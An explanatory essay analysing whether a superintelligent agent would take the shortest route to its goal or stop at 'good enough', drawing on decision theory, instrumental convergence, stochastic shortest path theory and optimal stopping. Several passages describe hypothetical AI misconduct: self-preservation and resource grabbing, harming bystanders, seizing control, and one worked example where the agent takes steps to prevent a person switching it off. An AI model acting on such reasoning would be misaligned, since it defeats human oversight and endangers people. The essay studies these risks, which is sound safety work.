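# Would a superintelligent system take the shortest route to its goal, and could it stop at "good enough"?

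## The argument and the ideas it needs

A superintelligent system is a hypothetical AI that is far better than any human at predicting, planning and choosing means to ends. Much of the theory about how one would behave goes back to a handful of papers from 2007 to 2012. These papers argued that, with almost any goal, a capable enough system would have reason to gather resources, avoid shutdown and keep working long after a person would call the job done. A common reply is that such a system could get its result in countless ways, so it would have no need to hurry, seize anything or overdo the job.

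Take a system with the task of painting one car pink. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, asked how to build a system that could paint all cars pink without turning everything it could ever reach into pink-painted cars. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue), has the single car. Suppose the system could do the job in a thousand ways. It could buy a spray can and hire someone to use it, book a body shop, build a robot arm, or take over a paint company. Each route ends with a pink car, and a pink car is all the system is after. From there the argument goes:

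1. The agent can reach its goal by any of many means.
2. Only the goal matters to the agent.
3. So the agent has no reason to rank the means.
4. So it has no reason to hurry, economise, gather resources or do more than enough.

We call this the indifference argument. People make it mostly in conversation and on forums, and it seems to have no standard published statement. They draw different conclusions from it: that a superintelligent system would take the shortest route to its goal, that it would stop at "enough", and that a system that did either would be safe. The premises support some of these conclusions much more strongly than others, so we need to consider each one separately.

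The shortest-route claim is the weakest, because the premises count against it. An agent with no reason to rank the means has no reason to prefer the shortest. If there are a thousand ways to get a pink car and ten of them take less than an hour, an agent that is equally likely to choose any of them will choose a quick one 1% of the time. A capable agent will favour the short route only if it considers long routes worse, either because it counts time, steps or energy against a plan or because longer plans fail more often.

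Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with current methods would wipe out humanity. In the book's online supplement, under *Instrumental Convergence*, they write that a superintelligence would prefer faster plans, all else equal, because a plan that takes a week leaves fewer chances for something to go wrong than one that takes a century. If, for illustration, each week carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the plan, the one-week plan would succeed 99.9% of the time and the hundred-year plan about 0.5% of the time. On this argument, the agent prefers speed only because it makes the plan more reliable, so it would prefer a slower plan if that were more reliable, as when a paint job needs two coats and a day to dry.

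Stopping at enough seems to fit the premises better, but they permit stopping without requiring it. A person who has painted the car stops because painting another would take an afternoon and another tin of paint. Premise 2 removes those demands on time and materials, so although the agent has no reason to paint a second car, it also has no reason not to.

Premise 2 has serious consequences for safety. If only the goal matters, the neighbour whose paint the system takes does not matter. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which a system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives tumours to every living human, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. In this case, the shortest route, measured in time, is catastrophic.

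Thorstad, a philosopher, does not expect real systems to behave like this, and his reason amounts to denying premise 2. Agents usually have several goals. Money would help with many of his own aims, but he would not rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He put Russell's case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, which listed sensible research strategies and refused to induce tumours. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do if it could act. Still, the objection is a good one. An agent that cares about bystanders is safer because it prefers some means to others, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to make agents safe by making them indifferent between means.

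### Maximisers, satisficers and capped goals

Whether an agent has reason to rank its means depends on how it chooses, which decision theory describes in fairly exact terms. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) roughly defines an agent as a system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and behaves in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals. Its final goals are what it values for its own sake. Its intermediate goals, which the literature usually calls instrumental, are things it pursues because they lead to something else. If an agent's final goal is a pink car, getting a tin of paint is an intermediate goal.

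To handle uncertainty, theorists give each possible outcome a number, its utility, that stands for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of a plan is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the plan makes each outcome. Three further terms build on this:

- A **maximiser** picks the plan with the highest expected utility.
- A **satisficer** accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set threshold.
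- A **capped goal** is one whose value stops rising at some point. "At least one pink car" is capped, and "as many pink cars as possible" is not.

People often run the last two together. A cap describes what the agent values, while satisficing describes how it chooses, so an agent with a capped goal may perfectly well be a maximiser. Suppose the system has three plans (the probabilities 0.999 and 0.9999, and the threshold used below, are Arbital's; the rest is made up):

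| Plan | Chance of at least one pink car | Expected number of pink cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One coat from a spray can | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Body shop, then an inspection | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Buy ten body shops, paint 1,000 cars, post guards | 0.9999 | 990 |

If every pink car is worth one point, the last column gives the expected utilities, and a maximiser buys the body shops. If the goal is capped, so that the first pink car is worth 1 and further cars add nothing, the middle column gives the expected utilities. The maximiser still buys the body shops, because doing so raises its expected utility by 0.0009, so a cap on the goal does not necessarily stop it from doing more. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 may take any of the three options.

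The table also shows when premise 3 is true. For a maximiser, it holds only when plans tie exactly, as they would if the goal were capped and every plan were certain to succeed. In Tarsney's formal account, an agent facing a tie will choose one of the best options, but the theory does not settle which. If one of the tied plans were even slightly less likely to succeed, it would no longer be among the best. So "can reach its goal by any of many means" has to mean "can reach it with exactly the same probability by any of them", which is a much stronger condition than the everyday phrase suggests.

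For a satisficer, premise 3 holds by design for every plan above the threshold. The indifference argument applies most naturally here, but the acceptable plans include the one with the guards. Arbital's entry describes the problem as a rule that permits a mild solution without excluding an extreme one. The rule also allows handing the job to a newly built maximiser.

Researchers disagree about how far any real system would fit these definitions. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Steve Omohundro (2009) drew on a theorem from economics to argue that self-improving systems would come to behave as maximisers, because any other behaviour leaves them open to waste. His example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, spending time and energy without ever becoming better off by its own standards. Tarsney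 assumes maximising for the sake of his proofs, but calls it a substantive assumption and is sceptical of arguments that optimisation must produce it. The sceptics seem to have the stronger case. Circular preferences are a real defect, but a satisficer that takes the spray can and stops need not have any. It has passed up a 0.0399 improvement in its odds, and whether that counts as waste depends on whether one already thinks it should have been maximising.

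### Instrumental convergence

The indifference argument also collides with the best-known thesis about superintelligent behaviour. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called it instrumental convergence. Some intermediate goals are convergent, in his statement, in that attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many different final goals and situations, which implies that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He gives five:

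- self-preservation, since an agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal;
- goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps its present final goals, because a future self with other goals would work towards other things;
- cognitive enhancement, or better reasoning and more information;
- technological perfection, or more efficient ways of turning inputs into valued outputs;
- resource acquisition.

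Each comes with qualifications about the resources required. Bostrom notes that an agent might prefer less intelligence if thinking uses enough resources. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

He also rejects a view close to the indifference argument, that a superintelligence with no rivals would see no reason to accumulate resources beyond some modest level. On this view, humans differ because they accumulate much of their wealth for status. He answers that mature technology makes resources useful for nearly any goal and very easy to get, since one successful self-copying space probe could start the settlement of a large part of the universe. Even an agent that cared only about a small region around its home planet could use the surplus to calculate better uses for that region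 and build stronger defences around it. This is an objection to premise 1, because if more resources make success more likely or better, the means are not equal. When the extra resources take almost no effort to get, an almost negligible improvement is enough to justify them. The objection is much weaker for an agent whose objective penalizes resource use.

Omohundro had reached similar conclusions earlier. *The Basic AI Drives* (posted in 2007, published in 2008) describes drives towards acquiring resources and using them efficiently, where a drive is a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. If "shortest" means least wasteful, the efficiency drive is the closest this early literature comes to supporting the shortest-route claim. Omohundro explained the reasoning in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). Improving efficiency uses resources once but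 brings benefits for the rest of the system's life, so the system gains most by doing it early. The system should also divide resources among its parts so that the last unit given to each adds the same expected utility, because otherwise it could gain by moving some from one part to another.

Omohundro's example is a chess robot built to win as many games as possible against good players. That goal is open-ended, so every joule the robot saves can go towards another game. If a system only has to paint one car pink, a joule left over once the car is pink is useful only for making the result a little more certain, and if the result is already certain, it has no use. Omohundro's argument for efficiency therefore assumes that the agent has something else to do with the resources it saves.

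Thorstad's main complaint about instrumental convergence is that Bostrom uses the word "implying" to join two separate claims, that resources raise the chance of a goal coming about and that agents will pursue those resources. He adds that the argument that AI will disempower humanity needs a stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. The indifference argument questions the same step from usefulness to pursuit, but for a different reason. Thorstad says that other values may hold an agent back, while proponents of the indifference argument say that an agent whose goal is already within reach has nothing to gain from more resources. Several mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to justify the step with theorems about power-seeking, whose assumptions about the agent's goals matter a great deal here.

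### Laziness as a safety measure

Some people would like to build in the indifference, or something close to it. A forum post called *Laziness in AI* observes that no lazy person has tried to take over the world, and proposes heavy penalties for hard work. Half of the system's total utility would depend on keeping its effort below a threshold in the next hour, half of the remainder on doing so in the hour after that, and so on. Staying below the threshold for the first three hours would therefore secure 87.5% of the total. One reply suggests estimating the energy in joules that each option needs. A system that values smiles would then prefer friendly words to wiring up everyone's facial muscles, because they take less energy.

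The idea of a lazy agent is close to the opposite of the indifference argument, although the two often appear together. A lazy agent ranks its means very strictly, by effort, so it takes the shortest route in the sense of the least work. The hope is that low-effort routes are also harmless. They often are, but an agent that needs paint would find it less work to take the neighbour's than to drive to the shop.

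Other proposals change how the agent chooses, or give it some of what it wants. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* sets out a research programme on agents that do not maximise an objective function. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that if an AI has picked up an unintended preference that is easy to satisfy, such as wanting a high score from a grader, developers should satisfy it for as long as they do not catch the AI undermining their control. Suppose the AI values what the developers offer at 99% of the best outcome for that preference, and is 90% confident that they will keep their word. It then gains by trying to seize control only if it expects the attempt to have more than about an 89% chance of success. This calculation assumes that all of the AI's unintended preferences are easy to satisfy. Redwood Research presents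 the scheme as help for a limited period, and expects that AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control.

In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject laziness as a safeguard. They argue that lazy AI is not the most profitable kind to build, that nobody knows how to give a system any disposition that would reliably survive into superintelligence, and that a lazy system might build a harder-working one to do its job. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, they also doubt that a system with many preferences could be fully satisfied, because one insatiable preference is enough to make the whole set insatiable. A person's need for oxygen is easy to satisfy, for example, but the same person's wish to improve the world is not. Katja Grace, however, allows in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk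 case* that even a strict maximiser might have an easily satiable utility function, or care only about the near future, and so lack the usual interest in controlling everything.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a system that could be fully satisfied could still be dangerous. A system content with a few solar systems' worth of material would still begin its work on Earth, and it might see humans as a threat because they could build a rival. Their deepest objection to relying on a system to stop at "good enough", in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, is that "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable pattern of planning than "push a little, not too hard, and build nothing that pushes harder". They offer this as a prediction based on what they see as a recurring lesson of research on the problem, and they cite no experiment that tests it.

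## When the best plan is the shortest plan

Yudkowsky and Soares base their prediction on judgement. The shortest-route claim allows a firmer test, because it is a claim about optimal plans, and mathematicians have studied those since the 1950s. Their standard model is the Markov decision process, which has four parts:

- states, the situations the agent can be in ("no paint", "paint in hand", "car is pink");
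- the actions open to the agent in each state;
- the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state;
- rewards, the numbers the agent collects as it goes along. A negative reward is a cost.

A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. Teaching slides from the University of Edinburgh define that total as R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on, where R₁ is the next reward and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. If γ is 0.9, delaying a reward by ten steps reduces its contribution to about 35% of what it would have been. If γ is 1, the timing of a reward doesn't affect the total.

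In the slides for *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto advise that a goal should specify what we want to achieve, not how to achieve it. A designer who follows this advice rewards the pink car but not the route, which is close to premise 2 of the indifference argument. Whether the agent then prefers a short route depends on the rest of the set-up. In the online tutorial *Solving a Maze using Reinforcement Learning*, the agent gets 100 points for reaching the exit and loses 1 point for every move, so the best solution is the shortest path. Without the penalty for moves, and with no discounting, every path that reaches the exit would earn 100 points, however long it is.

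### The stochastic shortest path problem

In the ordinary shortest path problem, points in a network are joined by links, each with a length, and the task is to find the path of smallest total length to a destination. In *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis studied a version with chance, where each action has a cost and moves the agent to one of several states with known probabilities. The aim is to reach the destination at the lowest expected cost. Others had worked on this problem under other names, beginning with Eaton and Zadeh in 1962, who wanted to intercept a randomly moving target in the shortest expected time.

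A policy is called proper if it reaches the destination with probability 1 from every starting state. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis assume that at least one proper policy exists, and that every improper policy, which might never arrive, has infinite cost from at least one starting state. Under these assumptions, and a technical one that always holds when each state offers finitely many actions, they prove that some proper policy is optimal. When no chance is involved, the optimal policies are exactly the shortest paths.

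So under this result an optimal agent does take the shortest path, but "shortest" means "lowest total cost", and the theorem assumes that wandering adds to that cost. Later authors often make this assumption more directly. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) assumes that every step has at least some positive minimum cost, to avoid problems with zero-cost loops.

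Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give an example of that trouble with three states, A, B and the destination. From A the agent can go to the destination and collect a reward of 1, or move to B. From B it can only move back to A. Moves between A and B earn no reward, and there is no discounting. The most the agent can collect is 1, by going to the destination.

The usual way to find this answer is Bellman's equation, which sets the value of each state equal to the best available sum of the immediate reward and the value of the next state. Here the equation has many solutions. For instance, A and B could both be worth 5, because the agent can step from each to the other, even though no reward of 5 exists. Even with the correct value of 1 for both states, stepping from A to B looks as good as leaving, since the agent can come back and leave later. An agent that chooses one step at a time and breaks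 this tie by stepping to B will move between A and B forever and collect nothing. If each step between A and B carries any penalty, however small, the false solutions disappear and the agent leaves at once.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis note that if the reward for arriving is also zero, going to the destination and circling forever are both optimal. This is the simplest case of the tie described in the indifference argument.

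### Two plans for one goal

Suppose an agent wants a pink car and values it at 1. It has a 3-step plan that succeeds with probability 0.99 and a 10-step plan, with an extra coat of paint and an inspection, that succeeds with probability 0.999. The agent completes every step of whichever plan it chooses unless something interrupts it.

| What matters to the outcome | 3-step plan | 10-step plan | Better plan |
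| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success alone | 0.990 | 0.999 | 10 steps |
| Success, minus 0.002 for each step | 0.984 | 0.979 | 3 steps |
| Success, with a discount factor of 0.998 | 0.984 | 0.979 | 3 steps |
| Success alone, with a 1% risk of interruption at each step | 0.961 | 0.903 | 3 steps |

If delay carries no penalty, the long plan scores 0.009 higher than the short one, and it would still score higher if it had ten thousand steps. If each step carries a penalty c, the short plan scores higher when 0.99 − 3c is greater than 0.999 − 10c. This happens when the penalty for the seven extra steps exceeds the 0.009 they add, so c must be above about 0.0013 of the value of the goal. If the goal's value is instead discounted by a factor γ per step, the short plan scores higher when 0.99γ³ is greater than 0.999γ¹⁰, so γ⁷ must be below 0.991 and γ below about 0.9987.

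A risk of interruption works like discounting. If an attempt has a probability h of being interrupted at each step, the chance that an n-step plan succeeds is multiplied by (1 − h)ⁿ. The factor 1 − h replaces the discount factor γ, and the two plans are equally good when h is about 0.13%. Discounting can also be expressed as a risk of interruption. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) treats discounted problems as a special case of stochastic shortest path problems, and the standard conversion adds a probability of 1 − γ that the process ends at each step.

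The break-even points depend on how much the two plans differ in reliability. Suppose a much more capable agent has a 3-step plan that succeeds with probability 0.999999 and a 10-step plan that succeeds with probability 0.9999999. The short plan now wins at a penalty of about 0.00000013 per step, ten thousand times lower than before. This is probably the best case for the shortest-route claim, because as an agent's plans all approach certainty, even a minute dislike of delay is enough to decide between them. But if the agent doesn't dislike delay and faces no risk from it, it takes the longer plan, which is more likely to succeed by 0.0000009. Greater capability makes both agents more sensitive to small differences, and which differences matter depends on the objective.

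The risk of interruption doesn't always favor a shorter plan. Suppose the agent could permanently remove the 1% risk of interruption at each step by taking two extra steps first. It would face the risk only during those two steps, so following them with the 3-step plan would give it a 0.970 chance of success, compared with 0.961 if it started the 3-step plan immediately. Speed would no longer matter once the risk was gone, so the agent would do even better to follow the two protective steps with the 10-step plan, for a total of twelve steps and a 0.979 chance of success. If the possible interruption is a person who might switch the system off, the two protective steps are what people who worry about superintelligence expect it to take.

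Which plan counts as "shortest" also depends on the penalties the agent faces, whether from its design or from its environment. A penalty on each move favours plans with few moves, a penalty on energy favours plans that use little of it, and discounting favours fast plans, however much they consume. With discounting, for example, the best way to get a pink car might involve a helicopter. An agent can also lose by waiting when its preferences include no discounting. If the universe's expansion slowly carries galaxies out of reach, an agent that wants those galaxies loses something by delaying, even with a discount factor of 1.

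Penalising an agent for work can even make it slower. In *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith study labour games, in which several agents must together perform an unpleasant action a set number of times before a deadline. Each agent wants the task done but wants to do as little of it as possible. The paper finds that an agent that cannot see the others' behaviour tends to put the work off. In these games, agents are penalised for working but not for waiting, so saving effort conflicts with finishing quickly.

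### When waiting costs nothing

The circling agent above could rightly have ended its search at any moment. Philosophers have described cases in which an agent that loses nothing by waiting does worse, because at every moment its best choice is to wait. In 1983, John Pollock asked when the owner of a bottle of EverBetter Wine should drink it. The wine "continues to get better forever", in the passage that Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reproduces. Drinking it on any day is worse than drinking it the day after, so an owner who lives forever and always takes the better option never drinks it.

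Discounting determines how long the owner should wait. If the wine's quality starts at zero and rises by one unit each day, and the owner's discount factor is 0.99 per day, waiting another day is worthwhile as long as it raises the quality by more than about 1%. The 99th and 100th days are tied as the best time to stop waiting.

The problem can arise even when the goal is capped, so it doesn't depend on the wine's unlimited quality. *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options* gives an example in which a person names any number r greater than zero and receives 1 − r units of utility. Nobody can get more than 1, yet naming half the chosen number would always have been better.

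The same thing can happen to the system with one car to paint. Suppose that each day of preparation (testing the paint, checking the weather, guarding the garage) halves the chance of failure, so that the chance of failure after n days is 1/2ⁿ. If there is no penalty for waiting, another day always helps, so the system never starts painting, even though its goal is capped and it maximises perfectly at every step. A penalty of 0.001 per day is enough to make it start after nine days, with about a 99.8% chance of success.

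Peter Vallentyne considers a similar series of choices in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001). An agent can produce one unit of value on day one or postpone, two units on day two or postpone, and so on, and producing anything ends the series. A maximiser postpones forever and produces nothing. A satisficer may produce once the amount available meets its threshold, but it may also keep postponing, since more will be available the next day and its rule never requires it to act. Vallentyne proposes applying the threshold to whole strategies, which rules out "never produce anything" but may allow "produce on day ten". This seems right, but it depends on the agent's ability to follow a strategy once it has picked one.

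*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) is mainly about that ability. In one of its puzzles, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven for one day in Hell. God repeats the offer each evening before the man can leave for Heaven, and the man accepts because each deal is good. He spends eternity in Hell while the number of days he is owed in Heaven keeps growing. Arntzenius and colleagues trace his mistake to judging each deal without considering which later deals he will accept. An agent that always gathers more resources before starting on its goal is in a similar position.

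The case of Fred, another of their characters, is closer to the indifference argument. He must say "0" or "1" on an infinite series of occasions, and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects the prize, so he is always indifferent between the two. He says "0" every time and wins nothing. They think Fred was irrational only if he could have formed an intention at the start to keep saying "1" but didn't. If he lacked that ability, none of his choices was a mistake. They conclude that rational agents should welcome the ability to bind their future selves.

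The procrastination paradox turns this kind of delay into a problem for machines that reason about their successors. In the paradox, there is an endless sequence of days, with a different agent acting on each. Every agent can press a button, and gets a utility of 1 if it or any later agent presses it. An agent presses the button only if it cannot prove that a later agent will. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent follows the same rule, so tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have proved that a later agent will. Today's agent trusts tomorrow's proofs, so it concludes that the button will be pressed after today and does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

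Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem that underlies the story, proved by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. It applies to an infinite series of mathematical theories, each of which contains ordinary arithmetic and can prove that the next is sound, meaning that whatever the next one proves is true. Such theories can hold only in "nonstandard" models, which contain extra numbers larger than every ordinary whole number. In effect, the agents can prove that someone presses the button on some day, but no one ever reaches that day.

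Unlike the wine problem, the button problem has a best option. Pressing the button today, or on any other day, gives the full utility of 1. The agents fail because they treat tied options as interchangeable at every step, as premise 3 of the indifference argument suggests.

As a forecast of how a real system would behave, this puzzle is probably little cause for worry. With a deadline, the last agent cannot pass the job on. And if there is even a one-in-a-million chance each day that the button breaks or that a later agent fails to press it, pressing today is strictly better. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* describes an earlier version of the puzzle, in which a sender transmits a message only if it does not believe that the message will eventually get through anyway. One way out is for the sender to assume that it will never do whatever it does not do now, which, in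 the paper's comparison, makes washing the dishes urgent.

All these repairs add a reason to act sooner, which the original goal lacked. A milder version of the problem occurs in chess programs that count only the final result. They can make aimless moves in won positions because a win in sixty moves scores the same as a win in six.

### Is there a "minimal-action principle"?

The term "minimal-action principle" seems to have no established use for agents, though it would be a natural name for a law that an intelligent agent must do as little as possible to reach its goal. The shortest-route claim can sound like such a law, similar to the one that light takes the quickest path.

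The closest term in the AI safety literature, the *minimality principle* or "Principle of Least Everything", concerns how dangerous a plan is rather than how short it is. According to LessWrong's entry, people who build the first artificial general intelligence should have it carry out the least dangerous plan that would stop later systems from destroying the world. The entry distinguishes this from the plan with the fewest risky-looking physical actions. The aim is to minimise dangerous thinking inside the system, such as a search for strategies across every possible domain. Builders need such a rule only because they cannot count on a system to be economical without one.

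The principle of least action in physics does not show that a superintelligent system would take the shortest route, because physical systems do not always minimize action. In simple mechanical systems, the action of a path is kinetic energy minus potential energy, added up over the whole journey. A physical system follows a path that makes the action stationary, which means that a slight change to the path leaves the action almost unchanged. A path of least action meets this condition, but other paths can too. For example, a bead that slides without friction on a globe follows a great circle, and between two cities it can follow either the short arc or the long one round the back. Both arcs make the action stationary, so a bead launched along the long arc will follow it.

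The principle of least action also compares only paths that start and finish at given places and times. Because the arrival time is fixed in advance, the principle gives no reason to arrive earlier. It also applies to things without goals, such as a stone falling off a cliff. The matter in a robot obeys it whether the robot hurries or dawdles. Özkural (2019), in *Epistemological and Ethical Implications of the Free Energy Principle*, presents least action as a physical basis for Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Even if that is right, preferring simple explanations is different from preferring short plans.

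The theory of movement comes much closer. In *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, Todorov and Jordan (2002) wanted to explain why people can keep achieving the same result with movements that differ each time. They showed that for typical motor tasks the best controller corrects a deviation from the average movement only if it interferes with the task. Suppose the task is to hold two levers so that their heights add up to ten. If one lever drifts up by one and the other drifts down by one, the sum is still ten, and the best controller leaves both alone. If both drift up, it makes a correction. Similarly, people reaching for a long, narrow target do little to correct errors along its length.

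This controller is an optimal agent that ignores differences between equally good ways of doing a job and does no more than the job needs. Corrections take effort, and in muscles a stronger control signal also brings more noise, so a needless correction makes performance worse. If corrections took no effort and added no noise, the controller would be indifferent between making the needless ones and leaving them out. A companion paper, *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002), calls the dimensions in which the controller tolerates variation "task-irrelevant", and which dimensions those are depends only on the task. A robot whose only task is to paint the car would have no more reason to correct a drift towards the neighbour's fence than a drift away from it.

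Todorov later proposed a model with an explicit cost of control, as *Evaluation of linearly solvable Markov decision process with dynamic model learning* describes. The agent incurs this cost when it changes the probabilities of the next state from what they would be if it did nothing. In the form given by *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization*, the agent minimises the sum of the cost of the present state, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled probabilities of the next state, and the expected future cost. The divergence is the cost of control. It measures how far the controlled probabilities depart from the uncontrolled ones, and it is zero if the agent does nothing.

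Suppose a boat is drifting towards a fork in a river and, without steering, is equally likely to go left or right. The agent wants it to go right, but there is a penalty for steering. Raising the chance of going right from 50% to 90% adds a penalty of 0.37, and raising it from 90% to 100% adds another 0.33. If going right is worth 1 to the agent, its best policy is to raise the chance to 73%. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* likewise describes the best policy as one that balances expected reward against a penalty for control and generally keeps some randomness. But if going right is worth 10, the same agent steers until the chance is 99.995%. How much the agent holds back depends entirely on how large the reward is relative to the penalty.

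In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed a "law of less work", which says that an animal equally rewarded, equally often, for two courses of action gradually comes to choose the less laborious one. This is nearly the claim that a system takes the shortest route to its goal, since the animal chooses between equally good means by effort. George Kingsley Zipf went further in 1949 and tried to derive much of human behaviour, including patterns in the use of words, from a principle of least effort. Both were writing about creatures that get tired and have to eat, which gives them reasons to save effort that a computer program does not have by default.

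None of these principles implies that agents in general will act economically. In control theory and in behaviour, economy comes from a penalty on acting, so a designer who wants an economical machine has to add such a penalty or rely on one the machine already faces. Even then, the result may not look modest. Zipf meant a person's average work over the long run, including work on problems they expect to face later, and someone who minimises that may work very hard today to build a tool that saves effort for years. A system with many cars to paint could start by building a factory for the same reason.

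## When it pays to stop at "good enough"

Looking for a better plan also takes work, and an agent that had to examine every possible plan before choosing one would seldom get to choose. This problem led Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, to a new theory of decisions. Economists usually assumed that a decision-maker knows all the options, foresees what each will lead to and can rank the results. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, replaced this decision-maker with "a choosing organism of limited knowledge and ability".

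Simon's organism sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, examines its options one at a time, and takes the first satisfactory one it finds. He later named this satisficing. In one of his examples, a person selling a house will accept $15,000 or more. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, though any sensible seller would prefer the second. Simon replied that the seller may never get to choose between them, because offers can come one after another. The seller then has to answer the $16,000 offer without knowing whether anyone will offer $25,000.

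The satisficers discussed so far may take any plan above the threshold. Simon's takes the first one it finds, so its choice depends on the order in which it considers them. If it considers taking over a paint company before hiring someone with a spray can, it may take over the company.

Stopping at "good enough" can shorten a search enormously. Simon tried his method on two middle-game chess positions, where eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. By looking only for sequences that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100. He also noted that a player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without worrying whether another move also forces mate.

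Simon's theory suggests that a very able agent would not be easy to satisfy, even though it could meet any ordinary standard at once. He used the term "aspiration level" for the standard an option must meet, and suggested that it rises when an individual finds satisfactory options easily and falls when they are hard to find. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) repeated that aspirations rise in "a benign environment that provides many good alternatives". Nearly every environment is benign for an agent that is far better than any human at finding options. He added that in the long run, choosing with aspirations that adapt in this way might even be equivalent to choosing optimally while accounting for the effort of searching.

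This counts against the idea that great ability brings contentment, but it is far from refuting it. Simon called the principle vague, and he took it from human psychology. A programmer can set a fixed threshold. Simon also described another response to easy success, in which the agent keeps its standard and considers fewer options. An agent that knows a thousand ways to get a pink car might look at the first three and pick one.

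### The cost of another look

In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon worked out what the house seller should do if they knew the probabilities of future offers. The lowest price the seller should accept on any day is the price they could expect, on average, if they turned down that day's offers and kept choosing well. The economist George Stigler later developed the same idea in an influential paper about buying a used car, where the buyer should keep looking until the cost of another search equals the expected gain from it.

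Ferguson's *Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter on the mathematics of stopping, solves a simple version exactly. Suppose the quality of each option is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and each look costs c on the same scale. If the best option so far has quality v, another look turns up something better with probability 1 − v, and the improvement is then (1 − v)/2 on average. The expected gain from another look is therefore (1 − v)²/2. The agent should stop once this is no greater than c, which happens when

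v ≥ 1 − √(2c).

The formula holds for costs c up to 0.5. Each new option passes the test with probability √(2c), so the search takes 1/√(2c) looks on average.

| Cost of one look | Threshold | Average number of looks | Average total cost | Average quality of the option taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
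| 0.0000000002 | 0.99998 | 50,000 | 0.00001 | 0.99999 |

When each look takes a hundredth of the effort, the agent looks ten times as often and still puts only a tenth as much total effort into searching. It also raises its threshold for accepting an option. If looking takes no effort, the threshold is 1 and the search never ends, much as the immortal owner of the EverBetter Wine never drinks it.

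Ferguson shows that the rule is the same whether or not the agent can return to an option it passed up. The threshold stays constant throughout the search, so an option rejected early would still be rejected later.

Discounting has a similar effect to a fee. If there is no fee but each look delays the result, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 per look should accept anything above about 0.63. A more patient agent, with a factor of 0.999, should hold out for about 0.96.

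In practice, options also differ in how much they cost to examine and how good they might turn out to be. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) extends the rule to such cases by giving each option its own reservation price. This is how good the agent's best find so far would have to be for examining that option to just break even. The agent examines the options from the highest reservation price to the lowest, and stops when its best find beats all the reservation prices that remain.

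Suppose examining a local body shop's offer reduces the agent's payoff by 0.02, and the offer is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. Its reservation price is 0.8. Investigating a strange idea reduces the payoff by 0.1, and the idea has a 10% chance of being worth 2 and is otherwise worthless. Its reservation price is 1, so the agent should investigate the strange idea first, even though it is worth only 0.2 on average and the body shop's offer is worth 0.5. If investigating the idea reduced the payoff by only 0.001, its reservation price would be 1.99. An agent that loses little by thinking therefore has reason to look into many unconventional plans before it settles for an ordinary one, which is a little worrying if nobody has checked how those plans would affect bystanders.

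An agent that has already found an option certain to give the best possible result gains nothing by searching further, so even a slight drawback to searching is enough to make it stop. A chess player with a forced mate is in this position. So the claim that a superintelligent system would stop at "good enough" is strongest when its goal has a top score, it can be certain of getting that score, and continuing has some drawback. Chess allows this certainty because the rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board, whereas someone painting a car can't be completely certain of the result.

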